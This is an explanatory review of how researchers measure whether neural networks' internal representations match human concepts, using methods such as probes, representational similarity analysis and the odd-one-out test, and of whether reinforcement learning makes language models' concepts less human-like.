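# Measuring how human-aligned a neural network's internal representations are

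## What is being measured, and what a before-and-after test needs

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many intermediate steps. At each step, the network represents the input as a long list of numbers, and these lists are its internal representations. Researchers in cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning compare them with human similarity judgments, brain recordings, other networks' representations and concepts that people have names for. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, surveyed all three fields and defined their common subject, representational alignment, as the degree to which two systems' internal representations agree.

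A representation is human-aligned if it resembles human representations, or if people can describe it in human concepts. Alignment in this sense does not imply good values, since a network could categorize things exactly as people do and still behave badly. Muttenthaler and colleagues treat value alignment as a separate strand of research.

Measuring this alignment has become more pressing with language models, because developers now train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results. Those results are fairly easy to check, but it is much harder to check whether the model's internal concepts are still ones that people share. The available tools also measure rather different things.

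### Layers, activations and readouts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which updates it. The numbers at a given layer are called activations. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers and 1,536 activations per token at each layer. Each token is therefore a point in a 1,536-dimensional space at every layer.

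The raw coordinates mean little to a human reader. One way to interpret them is with a linear readout, the simplest kind of probe. It is a weighted sum of the activations, with weights fitted to predict a property that a person has named. To find out whether a layer carries the property "this sentence is about money", a researcher records activations for a few thousand labelled sentences, fits the weights on some of them and checks the predictions on the rest. If the probe works, the property lies along a direction in the space. If it fails, the property may still be present. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses the difference between information that is present and information that a linear readout can decode, since a network may hold a fact in a form that no weighted sum recovers. A more powerful probe might recover the fact, but it can also learn the task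 by itself, and then its success reveals little about the network.

The other approach uses distances instead of individual directions. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) treats each stimulus as a point, and the geometry of a representation as the table of distances between all pairs of points. The table records that "dog" is near "wolf" and far from "invoice", regardless of which of the 1,536 numbers account for those distances. Researchers can therefore compare systems that have no parts in common, such as a network, a patch of cortex and a person who rates pairs of words for similarity.

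### Why reinforcement learning raises the question

A base model is a language model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. People wrote most of that text, and keeping track of the things they write about helps a model predict what they write. So pretraining creates at least some pressure toward human concepts.

Everything after pretraining is post-training. *Select and Improve* (2026) gives its two main forms in a single notation, where π(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) maximises

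Σ log π(y | x), summed over the prompt-response pairs in a dataset.

Reinforcement learning (RL) maximises

Σ E[R(x, y)], with y drawn from π(· | x), summed over the prompts in a dataset,

where the reward R is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. In SFT the responses come from outside, often from human experts, and the model learns to imitate them; *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likens this to behaviour cloning, an older method of learning from demonstrations. In RL the model writes its own responses, and only the score comes from outside. The reward is outcome-based, as *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) defines the term, when it depends on the final answer and on nothing in the reasoning that led there.

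The best-known case is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers took a base model and rewarded it for correct answers, with a small added requirement to put its reasoning between tags. They skipped SFT because they believed human demonstrations cap a model's performance and keep it from exploring "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

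Suppose two internal computations reach the same correct answer, one through concepts any mathematician would recognise and the other through a quantity nobody has a name for. Both earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the recognisable concepts. If the unnamed quantity gives the right answer slightly more often, training will strengthen it. The reward doesn't penalise human concepts, but training can still move the network away from them if something else works better.

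*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay on a University of Chicago website, argues that the chance is considerable for some concepts. There are many workable ways to divide up the world, and human needs played a large part in selecting ours. Hard tasks may reward abstractions that people haven't found, especially if the world is very different from our picture of it. But the essay argues that concepts of everyday objects will probably stay the same, since there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use. Theoretical and mathematical concepts are more likely to change, as are concepts invented for a special purpose, like those of chess. Outcome-based RL takes place largely in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so a test that uses pictures of animals and furniture could easily show no change even if other concepts were drifting.

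### Outputs and written reasoning

People usually infer such drift from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, suggests that weak RL may only select among the human-like characters a model learned to imitate in pretraining, whereas strong RL moves it toward strategies that fit no such character. The post infers this from chains of thought that become less readable under heavy RL. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's chains, for example, were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

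A chain of thought is an output, though, so it can become less readable while the internals stay the same. A model with a single internal concept of a divisor can write the word in either language. A reader who knows only English can't follow the other one, but the representation of the concept hasn't changed. In training the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language. The chains became easier to read and performance fell slightly, but that reward acts on words, so it doesn't show whether any concept inside the model became more human. A model could also write fluent English while having very strange internals. Reading a chain as an explanation assumes that it reflects what caused the answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* concludes that outcome rewards alone don't ensure this.

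An experiment by Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gives an idea of how much a model's text can change while its weights stay fixed. They compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems, where RL had raised accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, raised its accuracy to 13.23%. They then let the base model write the responses, substituting the RL model's preferred token only where the two models' top choices differed, at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.44%, 90.5% of the gain from RL, and the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217.

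### The case that RL mostly reweights

That result also supports the opposing view, that RL mostly makes a model more likely to do what it could already do after pretraining. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued for this view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. RL-trained models score higher at k = 1, but base models catch up and pass them as k grows into the tens and hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained counterpart by about 9 points at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The team read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning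 for 24 of 25. If the base model could already produce the solutions, RL did not need to build new concepts, and the internal representations should look much as they did before, which is roughly what Du and colleagues report.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) argues that whether RL creates new capabilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model occasionally produces complete solutions, RL amplifies them. If it has the component skills but hardly ever combines them, RL can sometimes teach the combination, as in an earlier experiment where models had learned functions f and g but had never seen f(g(x)). If it lacks the skills themselves, RL has few correct answers to reward. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports compatible results from controlled training runs, where RL improved pass@128 only on tasks that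 pretraining had covered thinly, and only with problems at the edge of the model's competence. The reweighting results come mostly from school and competition mathematics, so they may not carry over to tasks that human text barely covers, where a model also has the fewest human concepts to draw on.

A more basic problem is that pass@k measures only answers, and two models can reach the same answer by different internal routes. The 4% figure has the same limit, because a model that changes few of its decisions may still have changed much of what goes into them. Settling the question requires examining the representations themselves.

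### Containment, readability and geometry

Measures of human alignment address three separate questions, and people often mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. *Containment* is whether human structure exists somewhere in the network. Probes test for this, as do regressions that predict brain activity from activations. *Readability* is whether people can make sense of everything in the network. *Geometry* is whether the network and people place the same things close together and the same things far apart.

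A toy network illustrates the difference. It has ten directions, each carrying one human concept, and they vary independently and by the same amount across inputs. RL then adds ten directions that carry something no person has a concept for, and leaves the original ten unchanged.

| | Before RL | After RL, new directions equally strong | After RL, new directions twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
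| Human concepts that a linear readout recovers | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Directions that people can describe | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Correlation with the human table of squared distances | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.24 |

The correlation falls in the last row because the squared distance between two inputs is now the sum of a human part and a new part. When the new directions are as strong as the human ones, the two parts vary equally and independently, so the total correlates with the human part at 1/√2, or 0.71. Doubling the strength of the new directions quadruples their contribution to squared distances, which lowers the correlation to 1/√17, or 0.24. The probes still score perfectly in every column, so a researcher who used only probes for human concepts would report that RL had done no harm.

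Geometric similarity also has a weakness, because a fall shows that something has changed but doesn't by itself show that the network has become harder for people to understand. Suppose RL adds no new directions and only triples the strength of one of the ten human concepts, as training on arithmetic might do for the concept of number. People can still describe every direction, but the correlation falls to 0.60, lower than when ten alien directions of ordinary strength were added.

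Neuroscientists have run into a real version of this problem. For years they judged vision networks by how well the networks' activations predicted the responses of neurons, which is a containment test. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) instead predicted the network's units from neurons in the monkey inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition. They used 1,320 images of subjects such as bears, faces and cars, according to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). The reverse prediction was much worse. Poor recordings can't be the explanation, because prediction between one monkey and another works about equally well in both directions. The networks contain much of what the neurons respond to, but also many units that have no counterpart among those neurons.

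### Comparing a model before and after RL

The two checkpoints, the copies of the model saved before and after RL, have to process the same inputs. This is easy to get wrong with language models because each model writes its own text. In the AIME experiment, the RL model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per response and the base model 0.3 times. Different texts would produce different activations even if the two networks were identical, so both models should process one fixed set of texts. The set should include passages from both models, because text from the base model may never bring out what RL added, and it should cover the subjects used in RL training.

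Any comparison with human data also requires a noise ceiling, the best score a model could get given how much people, or brain recordings, differ from one another. *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses* estimates the ceiling for brain scans by correlating each participant's table of distances with the average table of all the others, then taking the mean of these correlations. The ceiling matters for before-and-after tests because noise shrinks differences. Under a ceiling of 0.30, the toy network's fall from 1.00 to 0.71 would appear as a fall from 0.30 to about 0.21, and with few participants or few stimuli it might be indistinguishable from chance. Schütt and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from having limited samples by resampling both the people and the stimuli, so that conclusions can extend to new people and new stimuli.

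The null baseline, at the other end of the scale, is the score that something gets when it ought to fail. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied a popular readability score, based on sparse autoencoders (small networks that split activations into simpler features), to language models with random weights. In many settings these models scored about as well as trained ones, and the score fell to chance only when random noise replaced the tokens. If a network that has learned nothing gets a high score, an equally high score after RL is poor evidence that human concepts survived. Probes have the same problem. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) offers a partial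 remedy, which is to train a second probe on arbitrary labels, one assigned to each word. That probe can succeed only by memorising, so its accuracy shows how much of the first probe's success might be memorisation too.

A score that stays flat after RL is ambiguous, because either the representations didn't change or the measure can't detect the change. To tell these apart, researchers need a positive control, which is a network deliberately altered in a known way. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026) provide something close to one in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained vision networks with an extra term that concentrated the variation in one layer into fewer dimensions, then compared the networks with recordings from 168 sites in monkey cortex. The share of variance in the network's units that could be predicted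 from the neural recordings rose from 12% to 29%, while prediction in the usual direction, from network to neurons, fell modestly. Researchers who ran only the usual test would have seen a slight loss of brain-likeness and missed the larger change. Part of the gain may reflect a simpler network, with less variation to predict. The worry about RL is the opposite change, that representations become less human-like, so the most useful control would be a network with non-human structure deliberately added.

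The last requirement is a model that has had SFT on the same data. Any further training changes a network's representations somewhat, so comparing the base model with the RL model can't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of several thousand more updates on mathematics problems. SFT may even change the model more than RL does. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that SFT created and erased many internal features, while RL altered few. SFT also needs written solutions, which RL does not, so the experimenter has to choose where they come from. Solutions written by people bring in human habits of reasoning, and solutions copied from the RL model bring in some of the behaviour under study. Published models are seldom a substitute for a matched pair. DeepSeek-R1 went through SFT on conversational examples, then RL, then SFT again, then more RL, so a difference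 between its base model and the final model could come from any of the four stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had only RL, which makes it a better subject, but it would still need an SFT counterpart trained on the same problems.

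## Similarity to human judgments: the odd-one-out test

To compare a network's geometry with a human one, researchers need a table of human distances. People can't write these distances down directly, so psychologists infer them from choices. In the odd-one-out task, a person picks which of three pictures is least like the other two. Given a cat, a dog and a candelabra, someone who picks the candelabra has placed the cat and the dog closer to each other than either is to the candelabra. The task has no rating scale, so people don't have to agree on what "7 out of 10" means.

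Most of this work uses THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 kinds of object, together with judgments that Martin Hebart and colleagues gathered online. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used the full set of 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) still begins its evaluation of vision networks with the odd-one-out test.

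### One triplet, step by step

A network can go through the same test without producing an answer. The researcher runs the three images through it, records the activations at one layer and works out which two of the three lists are most alike. The usual yardstick is cosine similarity,

cos(x, y) = Σ xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖),

where ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. It equals 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

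Suppose a layer has only three activations, which happen to track how round, edible and yellow a thing is. (Real layers have hundreds or thousands, and few of them carry such neat labels.)

| | Round | Edible | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Banana | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tennis ball | 2 | 0 | 1 |

For the lemon and the banana, the products add up to 0 + 4 + 2 = 6. The lengths of the two lists are 3 and √5, which multiply to 6.71, so the similarity is 6/6.71, or 0.89. The same calculation gives 0.60 for the lemon and the tennis ball, and 0.20 for the banana and the tennis ball. The lemon and the banana are the closest pair, so the tennis ball is the odd one out. The triplet counts as a hit if the person who saw it also picked the tennis ball. Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of all triplets that are hits.

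Guessing gets one third of triplets right. The noise ceiling is far below 100%, because many triplets have no obvious answer and people disagree about them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, put it at 67.67%. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, got 67.8% from 1,000 triplets judged by 30 people, by measuring how often each person's answer matched the majority vote of the other 29. The usable range is therefore about 34 points, and a score of 50% is just under halfway between guessing and the ceiling.

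### What raises the score

In an early large comparison, *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (2022), Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested dozens of vision networks on a first release of 1.46 million judgments. A network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark in which networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories, barely predicted its odd-one-out accuracy (the correlation was 0.10). The training data and training objective both affected odd-one-out accuracy, while architecture (the arrangement of a network's layers) and the number of parameters had essentially no effect.

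The effect of the objective is easiest to see in the team's many versions of ResNet-50, a common design, which were all trained on ImageNet photographs. One that learned to put the shuffled pieces of a picture back in order scored 39.56%, one that learned to match altered copies of the same picture scored 47.28%, and the best of those trained on category labels scored 52.82%. Even among the label-trained versions, two whose ImageNet accuracy differed by a quarter of a percentage point scored 45.78% and 52.82%, because their training penalised errors in slightly different ways.

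So changing the objective alone can move the score by 13 points out of a possible 34. This is encouraging for using the test on RL, which also changes the objective. But these networks learned from scratch on photographs much like those in the test, whereas RL on mathematics starts from an already trained network and may not involve any images.

The same team repeated the comparison with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which uses the whole table of similarities instead of three entries at a time. The researcher computes the similarity between every pair of items in the network, obtains the same table for people, and correlates the two tables. With 118 images there are 118 × 117 / 2 = 6,903 pairs. The human tables came from a different task, in which 20 people arranged pictures on a screen so that the distances between them reflected their similarity. The team used a rank correlation,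 which depends only on the order of the entries, so how widely people spread the pictures overall doesn't affect the result. As before, objective and data mattered, while architecture and size did not.

### Fitting a transformation first

Those scores use the activations as they are. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues also computed a second score, after learning a linear transformation that brings the network closer to people. They replaced each list of activations x with Wx, where W is a square matrix, and defined the similarity of two images as S_ab = (Wx_a) · (Wx_b). The probability that a and b are the closest pair in a triplet with c is then

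exp(S_ab) / [exp(S_ab) + exp(S_ac) + exp(S_bc)].

They chose the W that made the human answers most probable, with a penalty on large entries, and tested it on objects not used in the fitting. Scores rose for every kind of network.

| Network and what it learned from | Original activations | After fitting W |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, reordering shuffled pieces | 39.56% | 50.11% |
| ResNet-50, matching altered copies | 47.28% | 56.37% |
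| ResNet-50, category labels (best version) | 52.82% | 56.73% |
| AlexNet, category labels | 50.47% | 53.84% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, images with their captions | 46.71% | 60.64% |

AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, scores higher than CLIP on the original activations but almost 7 points lower after fitting. Fitting also nearly removes a gap caused by the training objective. A ResNet-50 trained to match altered copies of images scores 5.5 points below the best label-trained version before fitting and 0.4 points below it afterward.

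This happens because the original score measures whether the network's geometry is already human, while the fitted score measures whether a linear transformation can make it human, which is possible for many unhuman geometries. Suppose further training triples the "round" activation in the fruit example and leaves the others alone. The lemon and the tennis ball now have a similarity of 0.80, against 0.65 for the lemon and the banana, so the banana becomes the odd one out, which doesn't match people's choice. A matrix W that divides the "round" activation by three undoes the change, so the fitted score would be the same before and after the further training.

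Fitting can hide added structure in the same way. In the toy network of the previous section, RL added ten directions that meant nothing to people, and the correlation with the human table fell to 0.71 or 0.24. A fitted W can multiply those ten directions by zero, which brings the correlation back to 1.00. The fitted test therefore comes close to measuring only whether the network's representation contains the structure in human judgments, rather than whether the two geometries match.

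There is still a reasonable case for fitting. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites two classic results from psychology. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments are asymmetric and depend on context, whereas the distance between two points is the same in both directions. Robert Nosofsky found in 1986 that a geometric model can still match people very well if the weight on each dimension changes with the context. If people change how much weight they give to roundness and edibility from one occasion to the next, it seems harsh to fail a network for having one particular set of weights.

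Fitting destroys much of the information that distinguishes models. Avitan and Golan fitted a separate W for each of 20 vision models, using 4.5 million human judgments. They then used one fitted model to simulate human answers, matching the variability of real people's answers, and refitted all 20 models to the simulated data. The model that generated the answers should predict them best, but it did so in fewer than 80% of the simulations even with 4.2 million triplets, and in fewer than half with 100,000. In a larger set of models, the best predictor had the same kind of training as the generating model (with labels, without labels, or with captions) only 73.7% of the time. A base model and its RL-trained version are far more alike than these models, so a fitted score seems unlikely to distinguish them reliably.

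A high fitted score can also come with a badly distorted representation. Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues compared two transformations of CLIP ViT-L/14. They fitted the first only to maximise agreement with people. For the second, gLocal, they added a penalty for changing the similarities among images that the network already placed close together.

| | Original | Agreement only | gLocal |
|---|---|---|---|
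| Odd-one-out accuracy | 46.71% | 60.13% | 60.05% |
| Images that keep their nearest neighbour | – | 12.2% | 76.3% |
| Average accuracy at learning categories from five examples | 67.71% | 47.62% | 69.91% |

The two transformed versions have practically the same odd-one-out accuracy, but one has changed nearly every image's closest neighbour and lost 20 points on a practical task. Odd-one-out accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because three objects drawn at random from 1,854 usually belong to different categories, so people can answer using broad distinctions such as animal or food. Few triplets depend on whether a spaniel is closer to a terrier or to a poodle. If RL rearranged the fine structure within categories, odd-one-out accuracy might not change. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* partly addresses this problem by adding a second set of triplets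 that test different levels of the semantic hierarchy.

For a before-and-after comparison, a compromise is to fit W on the base model, freeze it, and apply it to the RL-trained model. RL starts from the base model's weights, so the two models' activations should still correspond roughly one to one. A fall in accuracy would then mean that training had changed something W depends on. It wouldn't prove that the geometry had become less human, because rotating the space would lower this score without changing any distances. The unfitted score would have to be reported alongside it, since rotation doesn't change that score.

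In the 2022 comparison, the training objective also affected which layer best matched human judgments. If RL shifts the most human-like geometry from layer 20 to layer 23, a researcher who looks only at layer 20 will wrongly conclude that the model became less human-like. The checkpoints from before and after RL therefore both need scores at every layer.

### The properties behind a choice

A network can score a hit without sharing the person's representation. If we delete the "edible" column from the fruit example, the network no longer represents food at all. The lemon and the banana still have a similarity of 0.89, while the lemon and the tennis ball have 0.80, so the network still picks the tennis ball as the odd one out and agrees with a person who was thinking about fruit.

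Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, measured how common this is. They computed the choices of VGG-16, a widely studied vision network, on 20 million triplets drawn from 24,102 pictures of the THINGS objects. They then fitted one model to the human choices and another to the network's. Each model predicts the choices by describing every object with values on a small set of dimensions. None of the values are negative, and most are zero. The model of human choices needed 68 dimensions, and the model of the network's choices needed 70.

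Two raters looked at the pictures that scored highest on each dimension, without knowing whether the dimension came from humans or the network. They judged most of the human dimensions to be semantic, meaning related to what a thing is or what it is for. They judged more of the network's dimensions to be visual, such as "round", "green" or "stringy", or a mix of visual and semantic. They also found the network's dimensions harder to interpret.

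RSA between the two systems gave a correlation of 0.55, which suggests moderate agreement but doesn't reveal this difference. Matching the dimensions one by one was more informative. The best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, but even dimensions that looked alike differed on particular pictures. For example, the network's animal dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and mesh. Presumably cages and animals often appear together in photographs, though the study doesn't test that explanation.

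To find out which dimensions determined each choice, the team removed them one at a time and recorded how much the predicted probabilities changed. Over 10 million triplets, semantic dimensions mattered most for people, while visual or mixed ones mattered most for the network. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice based on different dimensions.

RL could produce the same situation within a single model. It might replace a human concept with a different quantity that groups everyday objects in nearly the same way, and accuracy would hardly change. Repeating Mahner's analysis on both checkpoints would be a much better check than comparing their accuracies. It would also be fairly easy, since a network can supply 20 million choices without any new human participants. However, the labelling depends on a few raters' opinions, and Mahner and colleagues' two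 raters agreed only about 82% of the time on whether a dimension was visual or semantic.

### Other measures of human similarity disagree

If "human-like" were a single quantity, networks that did well on one measure of human similarity would do well on the others. In *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023) had people learn a hidden rule from pictures instead of judging similarity. In one task, 91 people gave each of 120 pictures to one of two cartoon dinosaurs with different tastes, and found out after each choice whether they were right. In the other, 82 people repeatedly chose between two pictures to collect rewards. The rule depended on how metallic, food-related or animal-related the pictures were.

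For each of 86 networks, the researchers trained a simple linear model on the network's activations for the pictures a participant had already seen, then used the model's output for the next picture to predict that participant's choice. This gave each network a score for how closely its learning resembled human learning. The researchers correlated these scores with the networks' scores on existing measures.

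| Existing measure | Correlation with the learning-task scores |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy, original activations | 0.54 |
| Odd-one-out accuracy, fitted transformation | 0.61 |
| A separate set of pairwise similarity ratings | 0.35 |
| Fine-grained choices between two similar images | none found |
| ClickMe, based on the parts of a picture that people consider important | −0.48 |

The first two figures probably make the odd-one-out test look better than it is. The learning tasks used THINGS pictures, and their hidden rules came from dimensions that Hebart's team had extracted from odd-one-out judgments. Given this overlap, 0.54 is not very high. The negative figure for ClickMe means that networks attending to the same parts of a picture as people tended to be worse at predicting how people learn from pictures.

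Whether larger networks appear more human-like also depends on the measure. Larger networks predicted human learning better, with a correlation of 0.48, but Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues had found no relation between size and odd-one-out accuracy.

These correlations all compare different networks, so the measures could still rise and fall together when a single network changes. However, Demircan and colleagues compared networks that other teams had modified to be more human-like, including some with the gLocal transformation, with the unmodified originals, and found that no method consistently improved the fit to human learning. DreamSim made it worse, even though its makers had tuned it on human similarity judgments. A finding that RL lowers "human alignment" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher names the measure.

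### Using the test on reinforcement learning

Training that deliberately targets human similarity judgments does raise scores on the test. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined nine vision models post-trained with AligNet, in which a model learns from a teacher already fitted to human similarity judgments. Their accuracy on triplets averaged 57.9%, compared with 48.0% for the same models without AligNet. This is an incomplete positive control for RL because AligNet moved the models toward human judgments rather than away from them, and it trained them on the same kind of judgment that the test scores.

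The test can also be adapted to language models. Xu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-70B, an open base model, a prompt that listed several descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, and ended with a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". They used the activations from which the model predicts the missing word as its representation of the concept. With 48 or more examples in the prompt, odd-one-out accuracy levelled off at 52.41%. The model did worst where people had relied on colour or texture, as might be expected of a model trained only on text.

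In that experiment, FastText, an older method that gives every word one fixed list of numbers, scored 43.49%. This is a more useful null baseline for comparing checkpoints than the one third expected from guessing, because a language model could lose most of its advantage over FastText and still do far better than guessing. The geometry of the representations also depended on the number of examples in the prompt. Its correlation with the final arrangement was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24. If RL changed how quickly a model picks up a prompt's format, a short prompt could make the model's concepts look different when they were not.

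Xu's team studied only base models, without fine-tuning or RL. A brief search found no study that ran the odd-one-out test on a language model's activations before and after RL, though one may exist. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (2025) comes fairly close. It tested small language models on word triplets and found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, often improved agreement with people, but it didn't isolate the effect of RL. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) does compare the effects of RL and SFT on activations. For each of several concepts, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of examples and tracked that direction through training. RL with automatically checked answers largely preserved the directions, while SFT shifted and compressed several of them. This fits the view that RL mostly reweights,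 but the researchers chose the concepts in advance and made no comparison with human similarity judgments.

Suppose someone ran the test on a model trained with RL on mathematics, and accuracy stayed at 52%. Sampling error would be small, since with 100,000 triplets the margin on a score near 50% is about 0.3 points either way, before allowing for the choice of objects. But the test could miss new structure in the model's representations. If RL has created directions that are active only when the model manipulates equations, activations along them will be close to zero for "lemon", "banana" and "tennis ball". The similarities among those three will then stay the same, and so will the score, however strange the new directions are.

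The human judgments have the same gap. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer the odd-one-out question in words, using 66 dimensions that Hebart's team had derived from the THINGS judgments. This task tests outputs rather than internal representations. They point out that the dimensions mainly describe objects. A few, such as "valuable", are more abstract, but they may not cover the abstractions needed for mathematical reasoning. A fall in the score would still be worth knowing about, since it would suggest that training on mathematics had disturbed concepts unrelated to mathematics.

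The obvious remedy is to build triplets from the material that RL trains on, but this is difficult because people may disagree about the odd one out. Given 16, 25 and 32, someone may pair 16 with 25 because both are squares, 16 with 32 because both are powers of two, or 25 with 32 because they are closest in size. With so much disagreement, the noise ceiling would fall toward one third, leaving little room to detect a change. Adding context could help, as in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, where people judge each triplet in relation to an additional image. A mathematical version could put the three numbers inside a problem, such as one about the areas of square fields. People who understood the problem would then have a reason to prefer one answer, and researchers could check whether the model's activations on the same problem group the numbers in the same way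 before and after RL.

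## Asking models what people were asked: two opposite findings about post-training

A language model can also take a similarity test the way a person does, by reading the question and answering it, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer or a measure of distance. Two large studies questioned models in words and reached opposite conclusions about post-training. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, found that instruction-tuned models were closer to people than base models. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found the reverse.

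### A concept map built from answers

Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models on the names of 128 objects from THINGS. Each prompt asked which of two objects was more similar to a third, and told the model to reply with the name only. Every model answered 35,000 of these questions. An algorithm then mapped the 128 objects in a 30-dimensional space so that the distances fitted the answers as closely as possible. If a model usually matched "lion" with "bear" rather than "banjo", the algorithm placed the lion nearer the bear. The human map came from the odd-one-out judgments that Hebart's team had collected.

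The axes of the two maps have no reason to correspond, so the researchers first had to line the maps up. Procrustes analysis shifts, rotates and rescales one map until its objects lie as close as possible to the same objects on the other. The score is

R² = 1 − (squared distances that remain between matching objects) / (squared distances of the human map's objects from its centre),

with both quantities summed over all objects. A rotated or enlarged copy of the human map scores 1.

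Suppose the human map has only four objects, at the corners of a square. One axis separates animals (lion, mouse) from artefacts (tank, button), and the other separates large things from small ones. If the corners are at ±1 on each axis, each object has a squared distance of 2 from the centre, for a total of 8. A model that doesn't represent size puts the lion and mouse at one point and the tank and button at another. In the best fit, each object is one unit from its corner in the human map, so the squared distances total 4 and R² is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

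Unrelated maps score above zero, because in 30 dimensions some rotation nearly always produces accidental agreement. Two random clouds of 128 points, spread evenly in every direction, would score roughly 0.16. The human map is less evenly spread, so the chance score for this test should be lower, but a score of 0.10 may still be mostly chance.

Instruction-tuned models scored significantly higher than base models (t = 5.11, where t is the difference divided by its standard error), though the gap varied widely between pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning was also the strongest predictor in a regression that included size, architecture and amount of training data. The result held for 213 emotion words.

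| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104 | 0.459 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.143 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.363 | 0.492 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.175 | 0.103 |

### Predicting individual choices

Binz and colleagues assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses. Each transcript covers one person's whole session, including the instructions and every response. In one experiment, for example, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the string was an English word and another if it wasn't. A model reads the transcript, and the researchers record the probability p it gives to each response the person made. The score is the average of −ln p, so lower is better.

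In one well-known puzzle, for example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Suppose 70% of people say 10 cents and the rest say 5. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 gets an average score of 0.61, the best possible without knowing more about each person.

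Post-trained models predicted people less well than their base models did in almost every direct comparison, but the differences were small. Cohen's d, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores, averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.11 means that a random score from the post-trained model would be worse than a random score from the base model about 53% of the time.

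However, the gap has grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the growing gap doesn't come from worse pretraining.

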